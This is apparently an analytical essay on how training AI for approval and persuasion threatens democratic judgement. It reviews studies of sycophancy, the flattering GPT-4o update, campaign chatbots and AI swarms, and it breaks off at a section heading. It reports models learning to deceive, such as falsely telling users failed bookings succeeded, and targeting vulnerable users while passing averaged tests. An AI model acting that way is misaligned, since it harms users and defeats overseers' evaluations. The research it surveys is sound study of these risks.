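An invented example shows when training on approval favours a falsehood. Some voters wrongly believe that crime in their city has doubled, and they ask a chatbot whether it has. Of those who don't check the answer, 60 per cent approve if the chatbot agrees with them and 50 per cent approve if it corrects them. Those who do check always approve of the correction and never of the false answer. If a share q of voters check, the average approval is

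- false answer: 0.6(1 − q)
- correct answer: 0.5(1 − q) + q

The false answer wins only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a fairly small minority of careful users can protect everyone else, provided everyone gets the same answer.

That protection disappears if the model can predict from the conversation who is likely to check. Suppose 20 per cent of people check. Always giving the correct answer gets 60 per cent approval, but correcting the people who check and agreeing with the rest gets 68 per cent. Training for approval then favours telling different people different things.

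### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to manipulate and deceive users when trained on their feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In most settings the original model also played the users, and in one setting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the answers. The researchers retrained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

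In one setting, users asked about politically contested topics while revealing their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree more strongly, even with the most extreme views. In another, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of a software error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

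The targeting experiment used therapy-like conversations in which users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. The researchers divided the users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their urges but still gave everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

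Such targeting is hard to detect with tests that average over many users. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

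Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that made some users reward harmful answers, so their experiment cannot show how common such users are. They reply that a small minority is enough, which is plausible, since some people do reward whoever agrees with them. They tested targeting only in the therapy setting, which is a greater limitation for the democratic argument. In the political setting, they assumed that every user gave exploitable feedback, so the results do not show whether a model would find the 2 per cent of voters most open to political manipulation.

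The planning horizon matters less here than it did for feeds. The harmful behaviour appeared when training covered only one or two exchanges, and extending training to as many as ten did not make the behaviour much worse, apparently because the longer training was unstable.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. It became a public problem for OpenAI after the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

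The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

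OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode counts partly against premise 4, the claim that correction comes too late, because OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days of starting its release. But this flattery was easy to notice, and a milder form could have passed the same tests and stayed in use. OpenAI also decided alone to withdraw it, and republicans in Maas's sense would object that the people affected had no power to demand the withdrawal.

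### Flattery and willingness to repair a quarrel

Models were sycophantic before that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Forum users have their own biases, but the result held up when the researchers compared the models with other human judges.

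The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, try to make things better or change something about themselves.

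Participants who got the flattering response were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Their willingness was lower by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined quarrels and by 10 per cent in the real ones (0.49 points on a seven-point scale, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). But they rated the flattering responses as better, and they were 13 per cent more willing to use the source again in the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues report a percentage. A company that trains on ratings or repeat visits would therefore tend to select the flattering chatbot.

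The experiments compared praise with condemnation, so much of the difference might have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. One conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that flattery alone may have a smaller effect, but it doesn't contradict Cheng's finding, because blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise.

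Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. When another 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

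Warning users about sycophancy may not protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning them about sycophancy, and others saw the same warning with an explanation of its harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

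These experiments concern private quarrels, and people may not treat political opponents as they treat friends or relatives. Flattery could still affect independent judgement, because a voter whose chatbot agrees with a mistake may become surer of it instead of discovering it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made users' political views more extreme. This problem differs from the one in the jury example, where the majority failed because everyone copied one adviser. A flattering chatbot gives each person a different answer, so it doesn't make voters copy one another.

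### Training a model to win votes

Chatbot companies train their models to please users, and a political campaign could train one to please voters. El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of training for elections, sales and social media in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title's "Moloch" comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and refers to competition that leaves everyone worse off.

For the election task, El and Zou used the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing. A language model wrote one-paragraph campaign statements, with instructions to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. It wrote two statements for each candidate in the training set. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters with different personalities, who each commented on both statements and chose one.

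In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the losing statement and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that the model had written before it. The method minimises the loss

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here a is the biography, m_y is the text that most voters preferred, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes that text. E is the average over all candidates. Doubling the probability of a winning text lowers its loss by about 0.69. A text that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won unanimously.

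The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the voters thought of the two statements:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λE[Σ log π_θ(t_i | a, m₁, m₂)]

The sum runs over the 20 voters, t_i is the comment from voter i, and m₁ and m₂ are the two statements. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. The extra term trains the model on the voters' reasons for preferring a statement, such as its tough tone. Neither loss includes a term for truth, so training penalises a false statement only if the voters reject it, and they had no biography to check it against.

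El and Zou trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared each with its original version. GPT-4o checked the models' statements for populist language and for what the researchers called disinformation.

| Model and training | Win rate above 50% against the original (pp) | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation |
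|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 26.69% | 5.70% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 30.01% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 29.87% | 7.23% |
| Llama, original | – | 23.02% | 5.08% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 24.45% | 6.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 24.97% | 6.41% |

Both measures rose in all four cases, although the models were instructed to stay faithful to the biography. Nobody asked for populism or invented figures, so the increases are a by-product of optimisation in the sense the numbered argument requires.

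### What the election figures measure

The first column, which El and Zou call a gain in "vote share", shows how far a trained model's win rate exceeded 50 per cent. A model with +4.87 won 54.87 per cent of the simulated choices between its statements and the original model's. Real voters also consider party, the economy and what they already know about the candidates, so a campaign could not expect to gain nearly five points in an election by changing one paragraph.

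The paper's abstract links a gain of 4.9 per cent to 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populism, but no single model produced all three figures. The gain came from Llama trained with text feedback. Both increases in harm came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.41 points. Llama's disinformation rose slightly more than Qwen's, by 26.2 per cent, and its populism rose less, by 8.5 per cent, so combining the two models' results doesn't consistently exaggerate the harm.

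The percentages also make the changes look larger than they are. The 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation is a rise from 5.70 to 6.97 per cent of statements, or about 13 more in every 1,024. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times and averaged the results. Repeating the check shows how consistent it is, but not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

The definition of disinformation is also crude. GPT-4o flagged any number or statistic missing from the model's instructions, so it would flag a correct unemployment figure that wasn't in the biography but miss a lie that contained no numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides society, but they accept that populism can reflect genuine public feeling, so a candidate's use of these phrases doesn't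 necessarily damage democracy.

Some of the simulated voters were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models won by more than before, from 3.99 to 7.10 points, and populism rose by 19.3 per cent on average. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and in one of the four cases it fell by 12.0 per cent. The models therefore did not have to invent figures to win. The evidence that training for votes increases populist language is stronger than the evidence that it increases falsehood.

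Results on the social media task were also mixed. With the original audience and text feedback, both models' posts received more likes, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent for Qwen and fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent for Llama. Competition for approval can evidently make a model more accurate in some conditions, but the paper does not establish which ones.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent found in simulation. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The survey also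 didn't test whether misleading claims made the descriptions more attractive.

A political version of the experiment would need to test real voters, preferably after they had heard from the other side. Opponents and journalists look for false claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts, which would reduce the problem. A better replication would also check whether every claim was true, including claims without numbers.

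One training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, which even a small campaign could afford to rent. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the company's safety checks rejected the job. They had no such obstacle with Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train on their own machines.

### Why rival campaigns may both adopt it

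If both campaigns use equally effective models, neither gains an advantage. Each may still adopt one, even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose that if only one campaign uses a model, it gains 5 points of support and its rival loses 5. Suppose also that each campaign that uses a model lowers public trust in politics, which both sides consider as bad as losing 2 points. These numbers are invented, and El and Zou did not measure loss of trust. The table shows the result for each campaign.

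| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +3 |
| **A adopts** | A: +3, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by adopting whether B refrains (+3 rather than 0) or adopts (−4 rather than −7). B faces the same choice, so both adopt and end up with −4 each, although they could have had 0 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, if g is the gain in support and c is the harm that each campaign using the model does to both sides, adopting it changes a campaign's own result by g − c, whatever its rival does. Both campaigns therefore adopt when g is greater than c, and each ends up 2c worse off than if both had refrained. The incentive to adopt depends heavily on the size of the real gain. With Qwen's simulated gain of 2.41 points instead of 5, it would shrink from 3 points to 0.41, and a slightly greater harm would remove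 it.

The table assumes that campaigns care about public trust. If they care only about winning, they lose nothing when both adopt such models, and all the harm falls on citizens. El and Zou compare this to a market failure, in which a business profits from an activity that harms other people. But parties that expect to meet in many elections may hold back for fear of retaliation, and voters may punish a campaign caught inventing facts.

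A penalty could also deter campaigns from adopting. In the example, it would have to take more than 3 points from a campaign if every offender were caught, and more than 12 if regulators or journalists caught only one in four. Offenders would be hard to catch because a populist paragraph from a trained model looks much like one from a human speechwriter.

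## Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a campaign statement, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments to measure how much these conversations change political opinions, and the results are some of the best evidence for premise 3. But the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, so the changes of opinion were intended. Any by-product must involve something those instructions left out, and the main candidate is accuracy.

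### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants typically rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a persuader and rate the statement again. The researchers assign some of them at random to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

with a statistical adjustment for each person's first rating. Suppose both groups begin at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 54 and the control group at 41. The effect is 13 percentage points rather than 14, because the control group moved by a point without any persuasion. A percentage point here is a step on the scale, not a share of voters. An average of 13 could mean that everyone moved 13 steps, or that half moved 26 and the rest stayed put.

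### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare AI systems with skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed a UK policy proposal by text, typically for about 14 minutes, while the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from information. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

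The human persuaders included 132 randomly recruited laypeople, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. A British fundraising firm supplied 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the randomly recruited laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

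| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control group (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the groups that talked to human persuaders. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. It held for all ten issues, and no individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI.

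Coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which 43 debaters used a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). The last row of the table compares these debaters with the AI systems in the same experiment, which puts the AI's lead before coaching at 6.0 points rather than 4.6.

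In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). This shows that the model's advantage can extend from opinions to behaviour, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than changing one's vote.

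### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the AI systems' advantage by making some of them reply at human speed and length.

The delay was simple to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

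target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words.

Under these limits, the AI systems tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), while AI systems without the limits remained about four points ahead. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore seems to depend more on how much information it supplies than on charm.

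Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the number of factual claims matters most. The limits reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But the limits changed speed, length and claims together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. The debaters evidently persuaded more with each claim.

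### Training for persuasion and its cost in accuracy

A year earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. *Science* later published the study. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the chatbots. The language model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate.

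One of their training methods used a reward model like those companies use to predict approval, but this one predicted changes in belief. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used the one the reward model scored as most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign would therefore not need the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

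| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (pp) | Share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.59 | Higher among models with the same later training |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
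| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | – |

Instructing models to supply facts made them more persuasive than seven alternative instructions, including storytelling. It also led several models to make more false claims. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

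The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, its accuracy fell further but it did not become more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, attributes the falsehoods to a chatbot eventually running out of good facts when it must keep supplying them. This fits the by-product case, because the operator wants persuasion, the system learns to supply more claims, and accuracy falls although nobody asked for lies.

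The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings. It would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent in the average condition. The number of false claims per conversation would therefore rise about sevenfold, from about 0.9 (5.6 × 0.16) to about 6.6 (22.1 × 0.297), while the share of claims that were inaccurate would less than double.

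At least for one-sided conversations, the 2026 experiments give little support to El and Zou's hope that real audiences might penalise invented facts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. But accuracy varied widely among the AI systems, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so developers can evidently limit inaccuracy even if listeners can't detect it.

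### Why personal details add little

Many warnings about political AI concern messages fitted to each voter's personality and opinions. Some early evidence supported this concern. In an experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians who used such messages. But these ratings don't show that the messages changed anyone's mind.

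Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. These methods increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and none increased it by as much as one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

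Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. That gain may come partly from the extra information a conversation contains. Tailoring may still matter even though personal data had only a small effect, because a chatbot without any data about a voter can respond to what the voter writes, and this may already provide most of the benefit.

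### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a well-known candidate are harder to change than opinions about a policy. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns in a December 2025 *Nature* study. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team told the chatbots to be respectful and factual. A conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

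The effect was larger among opponents. When the conversation was about policy, pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points and pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters by 2.3, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The team repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that across all the experiments in this study and the one in *Science*, opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Effects also reached double figures in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people probably had weaker opinions. This suggests that chatbots could matter more in referendums and little-noticed contests than in presidential elections.

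Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all of them were told to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". Lisa Argyle, in a commentary that Science News quotes, calls such fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". The experiments don't show a threat on that scale, because they did not measure whether rival campaigns and journalists would correct the errors before people voted.

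### How long the effects last

In the election study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lasting changes make it less likely that participants were merely saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

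This decay would do little to weaken a campaign that talked to voters in the week before an election, but a campaign that began a year earlier would lose most of its effect unless it kept talking to them. No one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections are already using chatbots to text voters. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies, as a Republican strategist explains in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, one of the firms that sell the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026, it had reached about half of its target of more than 100 campaigns for the year.

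The campaign loads its website, speeches and press releases into the system, and Convos says its agent discusses nothing else. After a conversation, the system scores the voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). CBS News reports that campaigns can also receive full transcripts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, uses another bot to check the agent's answers.

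Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening. In the 2025 experiments, though, telling chatbots to use deep canvassing made them less persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But the firm also wants to learn what voters care about, and listening may serve that purpose better. If a vendor began training its agents to raise the 0-to-100 scores, its objective would resemble that of the persuasion reward model. Restricting the agent to approved material would then limit what it could make up, but wouldn't make it mention facts that the campaign prefers to omit.

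Few recipients of campaign texts engage in conversation. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts that led to about 400 conversations (1.7 per cent). Vector reports more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts (about 1.2 per cent). KERA News gives a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent, but a reply may not lead to a conversation. Almost all these figures come from campaigns and vendors, and none measures whether anyone changed their vote.

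Josh Justice of Peerly, a rival texting firm, told KERA News that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and that a disclaimer would only partly help. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, another competitor, worries that users could provoke a bot into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice. Both have a commercial reason to criticise the product, but Bayar (2026) also warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that chatbots may make promises the campaign does not endorse. Such promises would weaken answerable power, because voters could not easily hold a candidate to a commitment that no person had made.

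### When a factual case becomes manipulation

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* contrasts the calm, evidence-based style of the chatbots in these studies with campaign messages designed to provoke fear and anger. Conversations with these chatbots look harmless by the signs of manipulation that the Council of Europe's ministers listed, because the chatbot argues openly and the voter can reply or leave.

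But true facts can still mislead. Suppose a chatbot defends the closure of a local hospital to a voter with 20 correct figures about savings and never mentions longer ambulance journeys. Each figure would pass a fact-check, yet the voter would misunderstand the closure's effects. An opponent in a public debate would bring up the longer journeys, but no opponent or journalist is present in a private chat, so the omission may go unchallenged.

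Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons why making more claims might persuade more people. Each claim might add to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people respond to reasons. But listeners might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Making many claims would then exploit a mental shortcut, which is closer to manipulation. The data are consistent with each of these explanations, so it remains uncertain how much of the measured persuasion was legitimate.

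One possible test of persuasion is whether it would still work if the listener knew who was speaking, what they wanted and what they had left out. The chatbots in the election study pass part of this test, because they persuaded participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). But knowing the speaker's aim does not help a listener recognise a false claim or a missing fact. A case built on factual claims can therefore harm democracy even when the speaker is open about its purpose, if the claims are wrong or one-sided and nobody can answer them.

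Disclosure can also be incomplete. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News about a woman who learned at the start that she was writing to a "digital assistant". After at least half an hour, she told it how she had come to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. Santalucia watched the conversation live. He also says the firm's agents can connect voters' personal experiences to the campaign's case. A voter who knows she is talking to a machine may not know that a person is reading, or that the campaign might use her story to persuade her.

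### Paid listeners, typed words and rival chatbots

The experiments paid people to take part, whereas voters can ignore a text. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested. They had still volunteered for a paid study, whereas Parsi's 23,000 texts led to only 400 conversations. If each conversation moved a voter by 3 points, the average shift across all the texts would be about 0.05 points. With the 12.9-point effect found in the 2026 experiments, it would be about 0.22. To shift the average opinion of an electorate by one point, a campaign would need to hold conversations with about a third of voters if each conversation moved them by 3 points, or about 8 per cent if each moved them by 12.9.

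This objection greatly weakens any claim that campaign texts will decide elections, except perhaps very close ones. It applies less to chatbots that people choose to consult, since those users are already paying attention. But the experiments tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so they don't measure how far an ordinary assistant would shift its users' politics.

Text also favors the AI because people type much more slowly than they speak, so a spoken debate would probably reduce its advantage in supplying claims. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot could out-persuade a trusted friend. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that campaigns already send billions of texts and that earlier research found video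 only slightly more persuasive than text. Their results are therefore relevant to much of campaigning, though not to doorstep conversations or family arguments.

Rival chatbots may also cancel out each other's effect on opinion. If one side reaches a share a of voters, the other reaches a share b, and each conversation moves opinion by e points, the net shift is e(a − b). The shift is zero if both sides have equal reach, and 0.12 points if they reach 6 and 2 per cent of voters and each conversation moves opinion by 3 points. Competition could even help voters if each chatbot pointed out what the other omitted. But the two sides rarely have the same money or reach, and even if their effects on opinion cancelled out, voters would still hear inaccurate claims. A voter who talked to both chatbots would hear about 13 such claims if both campaigns used the most persuasive settings from the 2025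 study.

Equal access would also leave power with the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The campaigns might not notice if the same model argued slightly better for one side, and voters would have no way to correct it.

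## Many AI accounts posing as independent citizens

A voter who knows that a chatbot works for a candidate can allow for its bias, but can't do so if the chatbot poses as another voter. An AI swarm of a thousand such accounts can also make it look as if most people already agree. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that swarms could infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus.

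Their article, published in *Science* in January 2026, is a forecast and reports no new experiment. They call the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims". They mostly assume that a person or a government builds the swarm and chooses its aim, so the threat is mainly misuse. Once the agents start to choose their own methods, they could also cause harm that nobody intended.

### From botnets to swarms

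In an older botnet, many accounts repeat the same messages on a fixed schedule. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm by five features. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Five advances could make such a system useful for political influence:

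1. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to local conditions and synchronise with a central program from time to time.
2. The agents could map who is connected to whom, find receptive communities and adjust their appeals to each.
3. Realistic faces, local slang and irregular posting times could defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike.
4. The agents could test many versions of a message, measure the responses and spread the most successful ones.
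5. Accounts could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

Most of these abilities exist separately, but in October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts while language models supply volume and translation.

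### When a swarm begins to optimise itself

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues sort AI influence systems into four levels. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate posts. At the second, people still direct the campaign but use networks of synthetic personas. The third level consists of adaptive campaigns, in which agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement. At the highest level, which the researchers consider speculative, agents also revise their intermediate goals.

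A swarm begins to optimise itself at the adaptive stage, when the measured response to one message determines the next without a person choosing it. Suppose an operator asks a swarm to build support for a new tram line and scores it on replies. Some agents write about journey times, and others hint that the line's opponents take bribes. If the hints get more replies, the swarm produces more of them. The operator chose to deceive the public but never asked for slander, which is a by-product of the objective, like the populist language in El and Zou's simulated campaigns.

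Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that a swarm with enough feedback might run millions of such tests, but the need for feedback seriously limits this. Suppose that 4 per cent of readers reply to one version of a message and 5 per cent to another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a tester must show each version to about 6,700 people. A million such tests would take more than 13 billion views. Larger differences take fewer views to detect (about 550 per version for 4 against 8 per cent), but a swarm that few real people see still gets little feedback.

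### How 500 agents can change a majority

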